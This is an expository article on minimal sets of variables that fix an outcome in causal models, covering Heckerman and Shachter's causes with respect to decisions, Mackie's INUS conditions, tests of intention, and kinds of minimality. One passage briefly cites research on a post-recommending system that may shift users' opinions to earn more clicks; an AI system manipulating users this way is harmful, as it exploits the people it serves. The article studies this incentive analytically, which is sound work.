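# Minimal sets of variables that fix an outcome in causal models

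## What does it mean for variables to fix an outcome?

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system in which some quantities determine others. It consists of variables and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its direct causes. Such models go back to the statistics of the 1920s, especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy among the fields that have since contributed. A set of variables *fixes* an outcome in a model if the values of those variables fully determine the outcome. Researchers look for such sets to work out what caused an event, what a person meant to achieve by an action, who bears responsibility for a result, and what a decision-maker can control. They usually want a minimal set, meaning one that would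 no longer fix the outcome if any variable were removed.

"Fix" turns out to have several meanings, and they disagree even about a model with four variables.

### Variables, equations and settings

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knew that it would, but the car was no part of his reason for lighting the fire. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this story to separate what an agent intends from mere side effects. They attach no numbers to it, but a few numbers turn it into a model that one can calculate with. The variables are:

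- D, Bob's decision: 1 if he burns the garage, 0 if he does not
- I, the insurance: 1 if the insurer pays, 0 if not
- C, the car: 1 if the fire destroys it, 0 if not
- U, Bob's utility, a number for how good the result is for him

The equations are I = D, C = D and U = 10·I − D. The payment adds 10 to Bob's utility, and the trouble from burning down a garage subtracts 1. If he burns it, then I = 1, C = 1 and U = 10 − 1 = 9. If he does not, every variable is 0. C does not appear in the equation for U because Bob does not care about the car.

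These equations run in one direction only. I = D gives the payment in terms of the decision, and rearranging it as D = I would wrongly imply that changing the payment changes the decision. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that in general an equation for one variable does not imply the rearranged equation for a variable on its right-hand side.

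A *structural causal model* has two kinds of variable, because most systems depend on more than the modeller describes. The *endogenous* variables, such as I and C, have equations. The *exogenous* variables are background factors whose values come from outside the model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model as a set of exogenous variables, a set of endogenous variables, one function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. All the randomness comes from that distribution, so once the exogenous variables have their values, the functions determine every endogenous variable.

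Suppose Bob's insurer may be bankrupt. Let E be a background factor that is 1 if the insurer is solvent and 0 if it is not, and change the equation for the payment to I = D·E. When E = 1, everything is as before. When E = 0, Bob gets no money whatever he does, and burning the garage leaves him at −1. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the background factors. (Halpern and many others call this a "context", and *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses "setting" for the model and the context together.) The version of the story without E has, in effect, a single setting.

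A model is *acyclic* if no variable depends on itself, either directly or through a loop. In an acyclic model, a setting determines all the endogenous variables. One can list the variables so that each comes after its causes, then solve the equations in that order. As Halpern observes, this yields exactly one solution for each setting. For the garage, the order is D, then I and C, then U. The order does not determine the value of D, which Bob chooses.

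### The graph

The graph of a model has one point for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. The garage graph has four arrows. Two lead from the decision to its effects, D → I and D → C. A third, I → U, is there because Bob values the money, and a fourth, D → U, because burning the garage costs him something. (Ward and colleagues, whose version has no such cost, do without the fourth.)

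A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as D → I → U. No arrow leaves C, so every directed path that reaches C ends there. The route from I back to D and then forward to C is not a directed path, because it follows an arrow backwards. Excluding this route makes sense because insurance payments do not wreck cars.

The graph contains less information than the equations. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models the trolley problem, in which an agent can pull a lever (A = 1) to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A for the death of the five and O₂ = A for the death of the one. The graph has identical arrows from A to O₁ and O₂, so it doesn't show that pulling the lever saves the five and kills the one.

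An arrow means that changing the cause would change the effect for at least one assignment of values to the other variables, but not necessarily for all of them. For example, the arrow from D to I stays in the graph even when Bob's insurer is bankrupt and his decision makes no difference to the payment.

What counts as a direct cause depends on which variables the modeller has included, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. If the modeller adds a variable F for whether the garage catches fire, the single arrow D → I becomes D → F → I. Fixing sets also depend on this choice, because they can contain only variables in the model. A claim that some set fixes an outcome is therefore always relative to a model, and a different modeller may reasonably get a different set.

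### Interventions

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting X to x is written do(X = x) or X ← x.

Suppose an aunt gives Bob the insurance sum whatever he does. The equation I = 1 then replaces I = D, while C = D and U = 10·I − D stay the same. In the graph, the arrow from D to I disappears and the other three remain. If Bob leaves the garage alone, I = 1, C = 0 and U = 10. If he burns it, I = 1, C = 1 and U = 10 − 1 = 9. Arson now lowers U by 1, whereas before it raised U by 9.

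We can do the same for the car by supposing that someone wrecks it whatever the value of D, so that C = 1 replaces C = D. Bob's utilities do not change, because C does not appear in the equation for U.

| Model | U if Bob burns the garage | U if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 9 | 0 |
| I held at 1 | 9 | 10 |
| C held at 1 | 9 | 0 |

Intervening on a variable can affect only the variables downstream of it along the arrows, so it doesn't support the same inferences as observing that variable. If we learn, in the original model, that the insurer paid, we can infer that Bob burned the garage and that Alice's car is gone, but we can infer neither if we make the payment happen ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill. When the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and meat is on the grill, the flame is high and the meat comes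 out well done. Forcing the flame to low makes the meat rare but leaves the gas level high.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

D has had no equation so far. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, distinguish *decision variables*, whose values a person chooses, from *chance variables*, which that person's choices affect at most indirectly. Decision analysts had long drawn both kinds in one graph, the *influence diagram*, often with a *utility variable* for what the decision-maker values. A *structural causal influence model* combines such a diagram with structural equations. Everitt and colleagues, who credit the idea to Dawid (2002), define each endogenous variable in the model as a chance, decision or utility variable. Chance and utility variables have equations, but a decision variable has none until an agent supplies one. Utility variables are real-valued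 and have no outgoing arrows. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable before choosing.

The equation the agent supplies is a *policy*, which gives a decision for each observation the agent might make. Adding a policy turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions work as above. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected total utility.

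In the plain garage story Bob observes nothing first, so his policy is simply to burn or not to burn. Give him a look at the insurer's books and he has more to choose from. Let S be a chance variable that copies the background factor E, draw an arrow from S to D, and let the insurer be solvent with probability one half. Bob now has four policies:

- always burn: ½·9 + ½·(−1) = 4
- never burn: 0
- burn only if the insurer is solvent: ½·9 + ½·0 = 4.5
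- burn only if it is bankrupt: ½·0 + ½·(−1) = −0.5

Burning only when the insurer is solvent is optimal.

Ward and colleagues point out that such a model can represent either the world or what the agent believes about the world. The difference matters for questions about intention. If Bob had not known that Alice parked next to his garage, the arrow from D to C would belong in a model of the world but not in a model of his beliefs.

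Everitt and colleagues also apply the framework to a system that recommends posts (D) to a user, where the posts affect the user's opinions (O) and both affect the number of clicks (U). The opinions occupy the same place in the graph as Bob's insurance money, and the worry is that the system will change them to get more clicks. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these models with explicit limits on which decisions are feasible. One of its examples is a consumer who lives for two periods. Given her initial balance and income, what seem to be several interrelated choices reduce to one, how much she spends in the first period. That amount determines her savings, which, with interest, determine her balance at the start of the second.

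### Three senses of fixing

Researchers have used causal models to define cause, control and intention, and each definition starts from one of three senses of "fix". Whether the insurance money fixes Bob's utility, and whether the car does, depends on which sense is meant.

In one sense, a set of variables fixes an outcome if, once the values of those variables are given, the outcome is the same whatever the agent decides. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), compare acts two at a time. If two acts give the variables in the set the same values in the same state of the world, they must also give the outcome the same value. The insurance passes this test for U trivially, because burning and not burning give I different values, so no two different acts agree on it. The car passes for the same reason. Anyone who knows what happened to Alice's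 car knows what Bob did, and therefore how well off he ended up. So a variable can fix an outcome in this sense without influencing it.

In a second sense, which requires influence, a set fixes an outcome if forcing its variables to certain values guarantees the outcome. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, treats the values of the set as an intervention and the outcome as its consequence. Both candidates fail by this definition. With I forced to 1, Bob's utility is 9 or 10, depending on what he decides. With C forced to 1, it is 9 or 0. Forcing D to 1 does guarantee U = 9, provided the insurance follows its own equation; if someone also blocks the payment, U drops to −1. Beckers distinguishes stronger and weaker guarantees by whether the remaining variables follow their equations or may take any values, and by whether the guarantee must hold in every setting or only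 in the actual one. Forcing D and I to 1 together guarantees U = 9 even under the strictest version.

The third sense concerns the agent's reasons. The test is to hold some variables at the values that the chosen action would give them and see whether another action becomes at least as good. If so, the set fixes the comparison between actions, rather than the value of U, because the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the action it chose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this test to define what an agent intends to affect, and Ward and colleagues adapt it. The table above contains the results. Burning the garage makes I equal to 1. If I is held at 1, not burning yields 10 and burning yields 9, so the insurance passes. If C is held at 1, not burning still yields 0 and burning yields 9, so the car fails. Of the three senses, only this one separates the money from the car, which the story seems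 to call for.

The test alone does not exclude every unnecessary variable. If I and C are both held at 1, not burning still yields 10, so the pair also passes, even though the car (C) is not needed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Ward and colleagues, therefore add the condition that no smaller set drawn from the same variables may pass the test.

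## Why ask for a minimal set, and what does minimality require?

A set of variables that fixes an outcome often still fixes it with an irrelevant variable added, such as Alice's car. Philosophers faced the same problem in an older debate about what counts as a scientific explanation, and they tried similar remedies.

### Irrelevant additions

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including a law of nature that the deduction needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two well-known counterexamples. In Henry Kyburg's (1965), a witch has hexed some table salt with her wand. All table salt hexed this way dissolves in water, and this salt is in water, so it dissolves. In Wesley Salmon's (1971), a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. All males who do so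 fail to get pregnant, so Jones fails to get pregnant. Both deductions are valid and their premises could all be true, yet the hex and the pills explain nothing because they are irrelevant to the outcomes. Salmon held that irrelevant premises ruin an explanation, even though they do no harm to an argument.

Hempel's demand for an indispensable law does not help, because both arguments need all their premises. If we delete the premise that the salt was hexed, the law about hexed salt no longer applies. We can see that the hex is irrelevant only by comparing that law with a broader one, that all table salt dissolves in water. A causal model includes this comparison, since one equation for dissolving covers both hexed and ordinary salt. Putting the salt in water guarantees that it dissolves, so a minimal set leaves out the hex.

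Minimality works less well for the pills example. If the pills never failed, taking them would be enough to rule out pregnancy for anyone, and so would being male. Each would then be a minimal sufficient set, and minimality would exclude only the combination of the two. Salmon used probabilities instead, counting a property as relevant within a group if it changes the probability of the outcome there. Among males the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. But probabilities leave much of the causal structure undetermined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a chain from A through B to C can produce the same pattern of relevance as a common cause B of both A and C.

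Tests based on what would have prevented an outcome can also count irrelevant events as part of a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) gives the example of someone who starts a forest fire by dropping a lit match. If dropping the match passes the test for a cause, then so does dropping the match and sneezing, because undoing both would still have prevented the fire. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause has a minimality clause, AC3, that removes the sneeze.

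### Removing what can be spared

In an ordinary investigation, a cause is rarely sufficient by itself. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary, because they know that an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit.

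Mackie calls a sufficient condition with no redundant parts a *minimal sufficient condition*. The short-circuit is an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. More exactly, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the fire example, X is the material and the missing sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start.

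Mackie acknowledges that "necessary" is slightly too strong. If an oil stove overturned in the same spot would also have set the material alight, the short-circuit could be replaced. But its set still needs it, because the material and the missing sprinkler do not start a fire by themselves. Mackie therefore prefers to call such a part *nonredundant*. Each member of a minimal set is needed for that set to fix the outcome, though the outcome may be possible without it.

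Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, finds the nonredundant parts by listing true conditions that together entail the event, then removing any that the entailment does not need. In his example, a prince breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it. Removing gravity from the list leaves its strength unspecified, which is different from supposing that there is no gravity. Gravity might then be so strong that the ball crashes to the ground before it reaches the jar. The remaining conditions no longer entail the breaking, so gravity stays on the list. Similarly, leaving a variable out of a fixing set that must guarantee an outcome means letting the variable vary, not setting it to 0.

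Strevens also removes details. If the list gives the ball's weight as exactly 2 kg, one can replace this with "between 1 kg and 10 kg" and the jar still has to break, so only the approximate weight made a difference. This weakening needs a limit. "Either a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" entails that the window breaks, but it is a poor explanation of a break that a rock caused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Strevens's later work therefore requires the alternatives to be *cohesive*, meaning roughly that they describe closely similar physical processes. In a causal model, minimality removes only whole variables, so a modeller who wants to ignore the exact weight must first replace it with a coarser variable.

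If we judge minimality by logic alone, an irrelevant condition can look indispensable. Suppose the grand vizier kills the sultan with poisoned wine, and a eunuch sneezed earlier. In the list of conditions that entail the death, we can replace "the vizier poisoned the wine" with "the eunuch sneezed" and "either the eunuch did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". The new list still entails the death, but not if we remove the sneeze. Strevens responds that each step of the entailment must correspond to a real causal process, and the step from the sneeze to the poisoning does not. In a causal model, this problem arises only if the modeller makes the either-or statement a variable.

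Backup causes are harder to exclude. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, describes five neurons. A and C fire together. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire, but C blocks B. It seems clear that C, not A, explains why E fires. Yet given the wiring and the laws governing neurons, the firing of A entails that E fires whether or not C does, and if we remove A, nothing follows about E. Hall argues that the demand for a real causal process does not exclude A either, because A may have some physical influence on E, such as changing the colour in which it fires. Given the wiring, {A} and {C} are each sufficient and contain nothing unnecessary, so requiring minimality does not rule out {A}.

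### Three kinds of minimality

Let R be a finite set of variables, and let P be a condition that each subset of R either meets or fails. A subset M of R is *subset-minimal* if

- M meets P, and
- no proper subset of M meets P.

(A proper subset of M is one that lacks at least one member of M.) *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) uses this definition of minimality for a wide range of problems in logic. *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) uses it for sets of events sufficient for another event.

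Suppose a lamp has three switches and is on if S1 and S2 are both on or if S3 is on. A set of switches meets condition P if holding all of them on guarantees light, whatever position the others are in. {S1, S2} meets P, and neither switch meets it alone, so {S1, S2} is subset-minimal. {S3} is also subset-minimal. {S1, S3} meets P too, but it is not subset-minimal because S1 is unnecessary.

A *smallest set* has the fewest members of all the sets that meet the condition. For the lamp, this is {S3}. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, since any proper subset that met the condition would be smaller. The reverse is false, because {S1, S2} is subset-minimal but larger than {S3}.

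Software testers often settle for less than either. In *delta debugging*, they start with an input that makes a program fail and reduce it to a part that still does. *WDD* (2024) explains that the smallest such part would be ideal but is computationally hard to find, so testers usually aim for a *1-minimal* input, from which they cannot remove any single element and still get the failure. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* generalises this to *n-minimality*, which requires that no input obtained by removing up to n elements still causes the failure. A 1-minimal input need not be the smallest, since {S1, S2} is 1-minimal and {S3} is smaller, although *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) describes a 1-minimal test case as the smallest subset with the desired property.

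A 1-minimal set need not even be subset-minimal. Suppose a staircase light has three switches, any one of which changes it. Flipping two switches leaves the light as it was, and flipping all three changes it. A set of switches meets the condition if flipping exactly those switches changes the light. The set of all three meets the condition, and removing any one switch leaves two, which fail, so the set is 1-minimal. But it is not subset-minimal, because each switch alone meets the condition.

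### When one deletion at a time is enough

The staircase light is a problem because a set can meet its condition while a larger set containing it does not. A condition is *monotone* if, whenever a set meets the condition, so does every larger set that contains it. Marques-Silva and Janota give "has at least K members" as an example of a monotone condition and "has an odd number of members", the rule for the staircase light, as one that is not. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) also requires that the empty set not meet the condition. If the empty set met a monotone condition, it would be the only minimal set, and no variables would need to be fixed.

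For a monotone condition, 1-minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. Suppose M meets the condition and we cannot remove any single member, but some proper subset M′ also meets it. Choose a member m of M that is not in M′. Then M without m contains M′, so by monotonicity it meets the condition, which contradicts the assumption that we cannot remove m.

This gives a simple way to find a minimal set. We start with a set of n variables that meets the condition and go through them in any order. If the remaining variables still meet the condition without the one being tested, we discard that variable. Otherwise, we keep it. After n tests, the remaining set is subset-minimal. No variable needs a second test, because if the set failed without a variable m, it will also fail without m after further deletions.

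With the lamp, the order in which we test the three switches for deletion affects the result. If we begin with S1, the other two switches still guarantee light, so we delete S1. S3 guarantees light without S2, so we delete S2 too. We have to keep S3, which leaves {S3}. If we begin with S3 instead, S1 and S2 still guarantee light, so we delete S3. We then need both remaining switches, which leaves {S1, S2}.

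Some ways of fixing an outcome are monotone, meaning that a set of variables that fixes the outcome still does so when more variables are added. If forcing certain variables guarantees the outcome whatever values the others take, forcing one more only narrows the possibilities. Heckerman and Shachter's condition, that two acts with the same effect on the set also have the same effect on the outcome, is monotone too, because acts with the same effect on a larger set have the same effect on every part of it.

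The test for an agent's reasons is not monotone. Suppose a tenant can rent a flat with a garden and no balcony (a = 1, b = 0), or one with a balcony and no garden (a = 0, b = 1) that costs 0.5 more. Her utility is 2a + b, minus any extra cost. The garden flat gives her 2 and the balcony flat 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she takes the garden flat. To find her reason, we set some of the balcony flat's features to their values in the garden flat and check whether the balcony flat becomes at least as good.

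| Features held | Utility of the garden flat | Utility of the balcony flat | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.5 | no |
| a = 1 | 2 | 2.5 | yes |
| b = 0 | 2 | −0.5 | no |
| a = 1 and b = 0 | 2 | 1.5 | no |

If she gets a garden either way, the balcony flat is better, 2.5 against 2. So {a} passes, which seems right, since she chose the flat for its garden. But {a, b} fails, because holding b at 0 removes the balcony that made the other flat attractive. Someone who started with both features and tried to delete one at a time could not begin, because the full set fails, and might wrongly conclude that the tenant had no reason for her choice.

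When a condition is non-monotone, a subset may satisfy it even if the full set does not. A set that satisfies the condition may also contain a smaller set that does, even if removing any single variable makes the condition fail. Establishing subset-minimality therefore generally requires checking every proper subset. A set of ten variables has 1,023 proper subsets, only ten of which leave out exactly one variable.

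### More than one minimal set

Now suppose all three of the lamp's switches are on. Besides asking which switches guarantee light, we can ask which ones would make the lamp go out if we turned them off and left the rest on.

| Switches | Does holding them on guarantee light? | Does turning them off darken the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| S1 | no | no |
| S2 | no | no |
| S3 | yes | no |
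| S1, S2 | yes | no |
| S1, S3 | yes | yes |
| S2, S3 | yes | yes |
| S1, S2, S3 | yes | yes |

The minimal sets that guarantee light are {S1, S2} and {S3}. The minimal sets that darken the lamp are {S1, S3} and {S2, S3}. Neither outcome has a unique minimal set.

The minimal sets also depend on what one takes for granted. If someone has taped S1 in the on position, S2 guarantees light by itself, and the minimal sets become {S2} and {S3}. *QuickXPlain*, an algorithm for finding minimal sets, handles such assumptions with a *background*, a collection of elements that are always present. The minimal set then contains only what must be added to the background. Mackie makes a similar point about ordinary causal questions. Someone who asks "What causes influenza?" may want to know what distinguishes people who catch it from people who do not, and then the virus is part of the answer. Or they may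 want to know why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus is then part of what Mackie calls the *causal field*, and the answer must be something else.

A list of minimal sufficient sets may still miss cases in which the outcome occurs, or include a redundant set. In an example from VanderWeele and Robins, A occurs if B occurs or if C and E both occur, and D occurs if E and F both occur. Among B, C and D, the minimal sufficient sets for A are {B} and {C, D}. Neither covers the case in which C and E occur without B or F. Adding E to the variables gives a third set, {C, E}, which covers that case but makes {C, D} redundant, because D never occurs without E.

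{C, D} is sufficient for A only as evidence, because D is an effect of E and forcing D to occur would not make E occur. VanderWeele and Robins give the example of a whistle that makes a unique sound. The sound is sufficient for someone's having blown the whistle, but it did not cause them to blow it. Similarly, the state of Alice's car reveals Bob's utility without affecting it. Requiring minimality does not rule out such cases, because the sound is a single event and so is already a minimal condition. Philosophers who hope to define causation by minimal patterns of regularity therefore need further conditions. *Reductive INUS theory* argues that even the strictest recent theory of this kind, by Baumgartner and Falk, fails to identify a unique causal structure in some cases. A structural causal model avoids this difficulty because the modeller specifies the direction of the arrows.

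### How guaranteeing sets and breaking sets are related

Each set that darkens the lamp shares at least one switch with each set that guarantees light. For instance, {S1, S3} shares S1 with {S1, S2} and S3 with {S3}. A *hitting set* for a family of sets is a set that shares a member with every set in the family. The minimal sets that darken the lamp are exactly the minimal hitting sets for the minimal sets that guarantee light, and the minimal sets that guarantee light are exactly the minimal hitting sets for those that darken it.

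To see why, suppose we turn off a set B of switches. The lamp stays lit if the switches still on include {S1, S2} or {S3}, and otherwise goes dark. So it goes dark exactly when B contains at least one switch from each of these two sets, which is what makes B a hitting set. The minimal sets that darken the lamp when turned off are therefore the minimal hitting sets.

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter built a theory of diagnosis on this relation in 1987. When a device misbehaves, engineers can often show that certain components cannot all be working. Reiter called such a group a conflict set. The minimal sets of broken components that would account for the fault are the minimal hitting sets for the conflict sets. *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking* (2021), which studies models of systems with clocks, similarly pairs the sets of timing constraints that yield a sufficient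 model with the sets for which the constraints outside the set yield an insufficient one. Both conditions are monotone.

The relation can fail if the condition is not monotone. In the tenant example, only {a} passes the test, so the minimal hitting set is {a}. But the test already fails when we hold both a and b, so the minimal set whose release makes it fail is the empty set.

It can also fail if the variables affect one another. If the lamp is rewired so that S3 goes off whenever S1 does, turning off S1 darkens the lamp, although S1 is not in {S3} and {S3} still guarantees light if we hold S3 on. Mackie gives a cricket example with the same structure. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured, so he cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so preventing only one would not have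 saved it. Preventing the injury would have prevented both. Mackie counts the injury as part of both minimal sufficient conditions for the defeat, and hence as necessary for it in the circumstances, even though neither the missing batsman nor the dropped catch was necessary.

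## Which variables settle an outcome whatever is decided?

If one thing causes another, two actions that leave the cause the same should also leave the effect the same. In 1994, Heckerman and Shachter turned this idea into a definition. They asked what people use the notion of causation for, rather than what causation is. For example, a smoker wants to know if quitting would affect whether they get lung cancer, and through which variables.

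### Fixed sets

Heckerman and Shachter's definition compares acts within a single setting, which they call a "state of the world", following the statistician Leonard Savage. An *act* assigns a value to every decision in a set D. Consider a smoker who will either continue or quit, and will either get lung cancer or not. There are four possible settings: cancer whatever the smoker does, no cancer whatever the smoker does, cancer only after continuing, and cancer only after quitting. Nobody can observe which setting is actual, because a smoker who quits never finds out what would have happened after continuing.

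Let x[s, d] be the value of x in setting s under act d. The *fixed set* F(D) contains each variable x for which, in every setting s that the decision-maker thinks possible and for all acts d and d′,

x[s, d] = x[s, d′].

The smoker's genotype is in F(D), since it is the same after either choice. Lung cancer is in F(D) only if the last two settings are impossible.

The *conditional fixed set* F(D|C) contains each variable x for which, again in every possible setting and for all acts,

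if C[s, d] = C[s, d′], then x[s, d] = x[s, d′].

The terminology is a little confusing. F(D|C) contains the variables that get settled, and C is the fixing set that settles them.

### How this differs from conditioning on evidence

F(D|C) depends on what different acts would bring about in the same setting. Despite the similar notation, this differs from P(x|C), the probability of x given C, which we assess by imagining that we have observed C. If C depends on the decision, nobody can observe it before choosing.

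A medical example shows how far apart the two can be. A doctor recommends a drug or advises against it, and the patient may or may not follow the advice. Suppose half the patients are of each of these types:

| Type of patient | If the doctor recommends the drug | If the doctor advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | takes it, cured | does not take it, not cured |
| Always-taker | takes it, not cured | takes it, not cured |

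A complier takes the drug only when the doctor recommends it, so the condition does not apply. An always-taker takes the drug and stays ill whatever the doctor recommends. The cure is therefore in F(recommendation | drug taken). Yet among patients who took the drug, the recommendation still carries information about the cure. Half of those who took it on the doctor's recommendation recover, but none of those who took it against advice do, because only always-takers take it against advice.

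Heckerman and Shachter claimed in the 1994 paper that if x is in F(D|C), then x is probabilistically independent of D given C. They withdrew the claim in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), using a version of this medical example. The mistake also affects their main theorem about graphs.

### Causes with respect to decisions

A set C of decisions and chance variables, not including x, is a set of *causes of x with respect to D* if it is a minimal set such that

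- x is not in F(D), and
- x is in F(D|C).

The first condition requires that the decisions can affect x at all.

In the simplest version of the smoking example, the only decision is whether to smoke. It affects smoking pleasure and lung cancer, which together determine utility. One set of causes of utility is {smoke}, because any two different acts differ in whether the person smokes. Another is {smoking pleasure, lung cancer}, because if smoking and not smoking would lead to the same pleasure and the same lung cancer outcome, they would also lead to the same utility.

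Whether the second set is minimal depends on which settings are possible. It is minimal if some people would enjoy smoking without getting lung cancer and others would get lung cancer from smoking without enjoying it, because neither variable is then enough by itself. If everyone enjoyed smoking, pleasure would reveal the decision, just as the state of Alice's car reveals Bob's, and {smoking pleasure} would be a set of causes by itself.

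Genotype causes nothing in this version, however strongly it affects who gets cancer. Within any one setting it has the same value under every act, so requiring two acts to agree on it excludes nothing, and a minimal set leaves it out. If retroviral therapy can alter a person's genes, and the decision whether to have it is added, genotype is no longer in the fixed set, and {retroviral therapy} is a set of causes of it. For lung cancer, {smoke} is no longer enough, because two acts that both include smoking may differ in whether they include the therapy, and so in whether cancer follows. {smoke, genotype} is now a set of causes of lung cancer.

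Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, consider a patient whose cure depends on a drug and on genotype. If gene therapy affects the cure through a side effect as well as through genotype, {gene therapy, drug taken} is a set of causes of the cure but {genotype, drug taken} is not, because two acts can agree on genotype and drug taken and still differ in the side effect.

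### When a graph shows the causes

It would be easier to find causes by looking at arrows than by going through settings. A set C *blocks* D from x if every directed path from a decision in D to x contains a member of C. Ideally, x would be in F(D|C) exactly when C blocks D from x. In an ordinary influence diagram this can fail in both directions, because the arrows into chance variables represent only probabilistic dependence. (In the models of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, they come from structural equations.)

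Suppose a gambler bets heads or tails on a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know the bet. If the modeller leaves the coin out, the graph needs no arrow from the bet to winning, since the probability of winning is ½ for either bet. Winning then appears to be in F(bet). But whichever way the coin lands, changing the bet would change the result. The missing arrow matters to a gambler who bet heads, lost, and wonders whether tails would have won, though not to one still choosing between two equally good bets.

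Heckerman and Shachter therefore define a *causal influence diagram* as an influence diagram in which every chance variable x is in F(D|Pa(x)), where Pa(x) is the set of variables and decisions with arrows into x. Without an arrow from the bet to winning, winning has no parents and would have to be in F(bet). Winning is not in F(bet), so the modeller must add the arrow.

This condition does not remove unnecessary arrows. Suppose smoking affects lung cancer, diet affects cardiovascular status, and genotype affects both lung cancer and cardiovascular status. If the modeller leaves out genotype, the diagram needs arrows from smoking and lung cancer to cardiovascular status, even though diet is enough to fix cardiovascular status. The arrows are needed because lung cancer in a non-smoker, for instance, suggests a bad genotype and therefore poor cardiovascular status.

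To exclude such cases, Heckerman and Shachter require the diagram to be a *D-map*, meaning that every independence in the probabilities also appears in the graph. The smoking and diet diagram is not a D-map, because cardiovascular status is independent of smoking even though an arrow joins them.

Their theorem applies to a causal influence diagram that is also a D-map. If x is downstream of some decision in D, and C is a minimal set (not including x) that blocks D from x, then C is a set of causes of x with respect to D.

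First, x is not in F(D). A directed path leads from a decision to x, so in a D-map x depends on the decisions, whereas every variable in F(D) is independent of them.

Next, we show that x is in F(D|C). Suppose it is not. Then, in some setting, two acts give C the same values but give x different ones. The parents of x fix its value, so at least one parent must also differ, and that parent is not in C. If it is a chance variable, one of its own parents must differ too. Repeating this step eventually leads back to a decision, which gives a directed path from that decision to x with no member in C. This is impossible because C blocks every directed path from a decision to x.

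Finally, no proper subset of C fixes x. A proper subset leaves some path open, so in a D-map x depends on the decisions given that subset. Heckerman and Shachter infer from this dependence that the subset does not fix x, but the inference relies on the claim they later withdrew.

The theorem can in fact fail. Suppose a doctor decides whether to refer a patient to a clinic. A referral makes the patient more likely to have a genetic test and more likely to take a drug, and a positive test also encourages the patient to take it. Recovery depends on the drug and the gene but not on the test. The gene affects the test result, but not who gets tested, and it affects who takes the drug only through that result. If the modeller leaves out the gene, the arrows are:

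- referral → test result
- referral → drug
- test result → drug
- drug → recovery
- test result → recovery

The last arrow is there because the test result carries information about the gene. With typical probabilities, this is a causal influence diagram and a D-map. The set {drug, test result} blocks every path from the referral to recovery, and neither variable does so alone. But the drug alone is enough to fix recovery. In a given setting, the patient's gene is the same whatever the doctor decides, so two decisions that lead to the same use of the drug also lead to the same recovery. So the set {drug, test result} is not a minimal fixing set, and therefore not a set of causes.

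The second part of the proof is unaffected. Shachter and Heckerman's 2010 definition of a causal influence diagram requires that any set that blocks D from x also fixes x. Such a set therefore contains a set of causes whenever the decisions can affect x.

In 1995 they also used a more detailed diagram, in *canonical form*. In this form, every chance variable downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents, and separate *mapping variables* represent the uncertainty. In the example of the doctor's recommendation, one mapping variable describes how the cure depends on the drug. Its values are "helped", "hurt", "always cured" and "never cured". In the clinic example, recovery would be a function of the drug and such a mapping variable. The arrow from the test result to recovery would disappear, and {drug} would block every path.

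### Why relate causes to decisions?

Heckerman and Shachter make causation depend on what decisions are available, which most accounts do not. They defend this choice as practical, arguing that if no available decision could change a variable, there is no use in identifying its causes.

They also think that naming the decision makes causal claims clearer. In their longer 1995 paper, they discuss the claim that gender causes breast cancer. Someone may believe that microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception would change both a person's gender and their risk of breast cancer, while a sex-change operation at birth would not affect the risk. Under that belief, gender is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the decision about microsurgery but not the decision about the operation.

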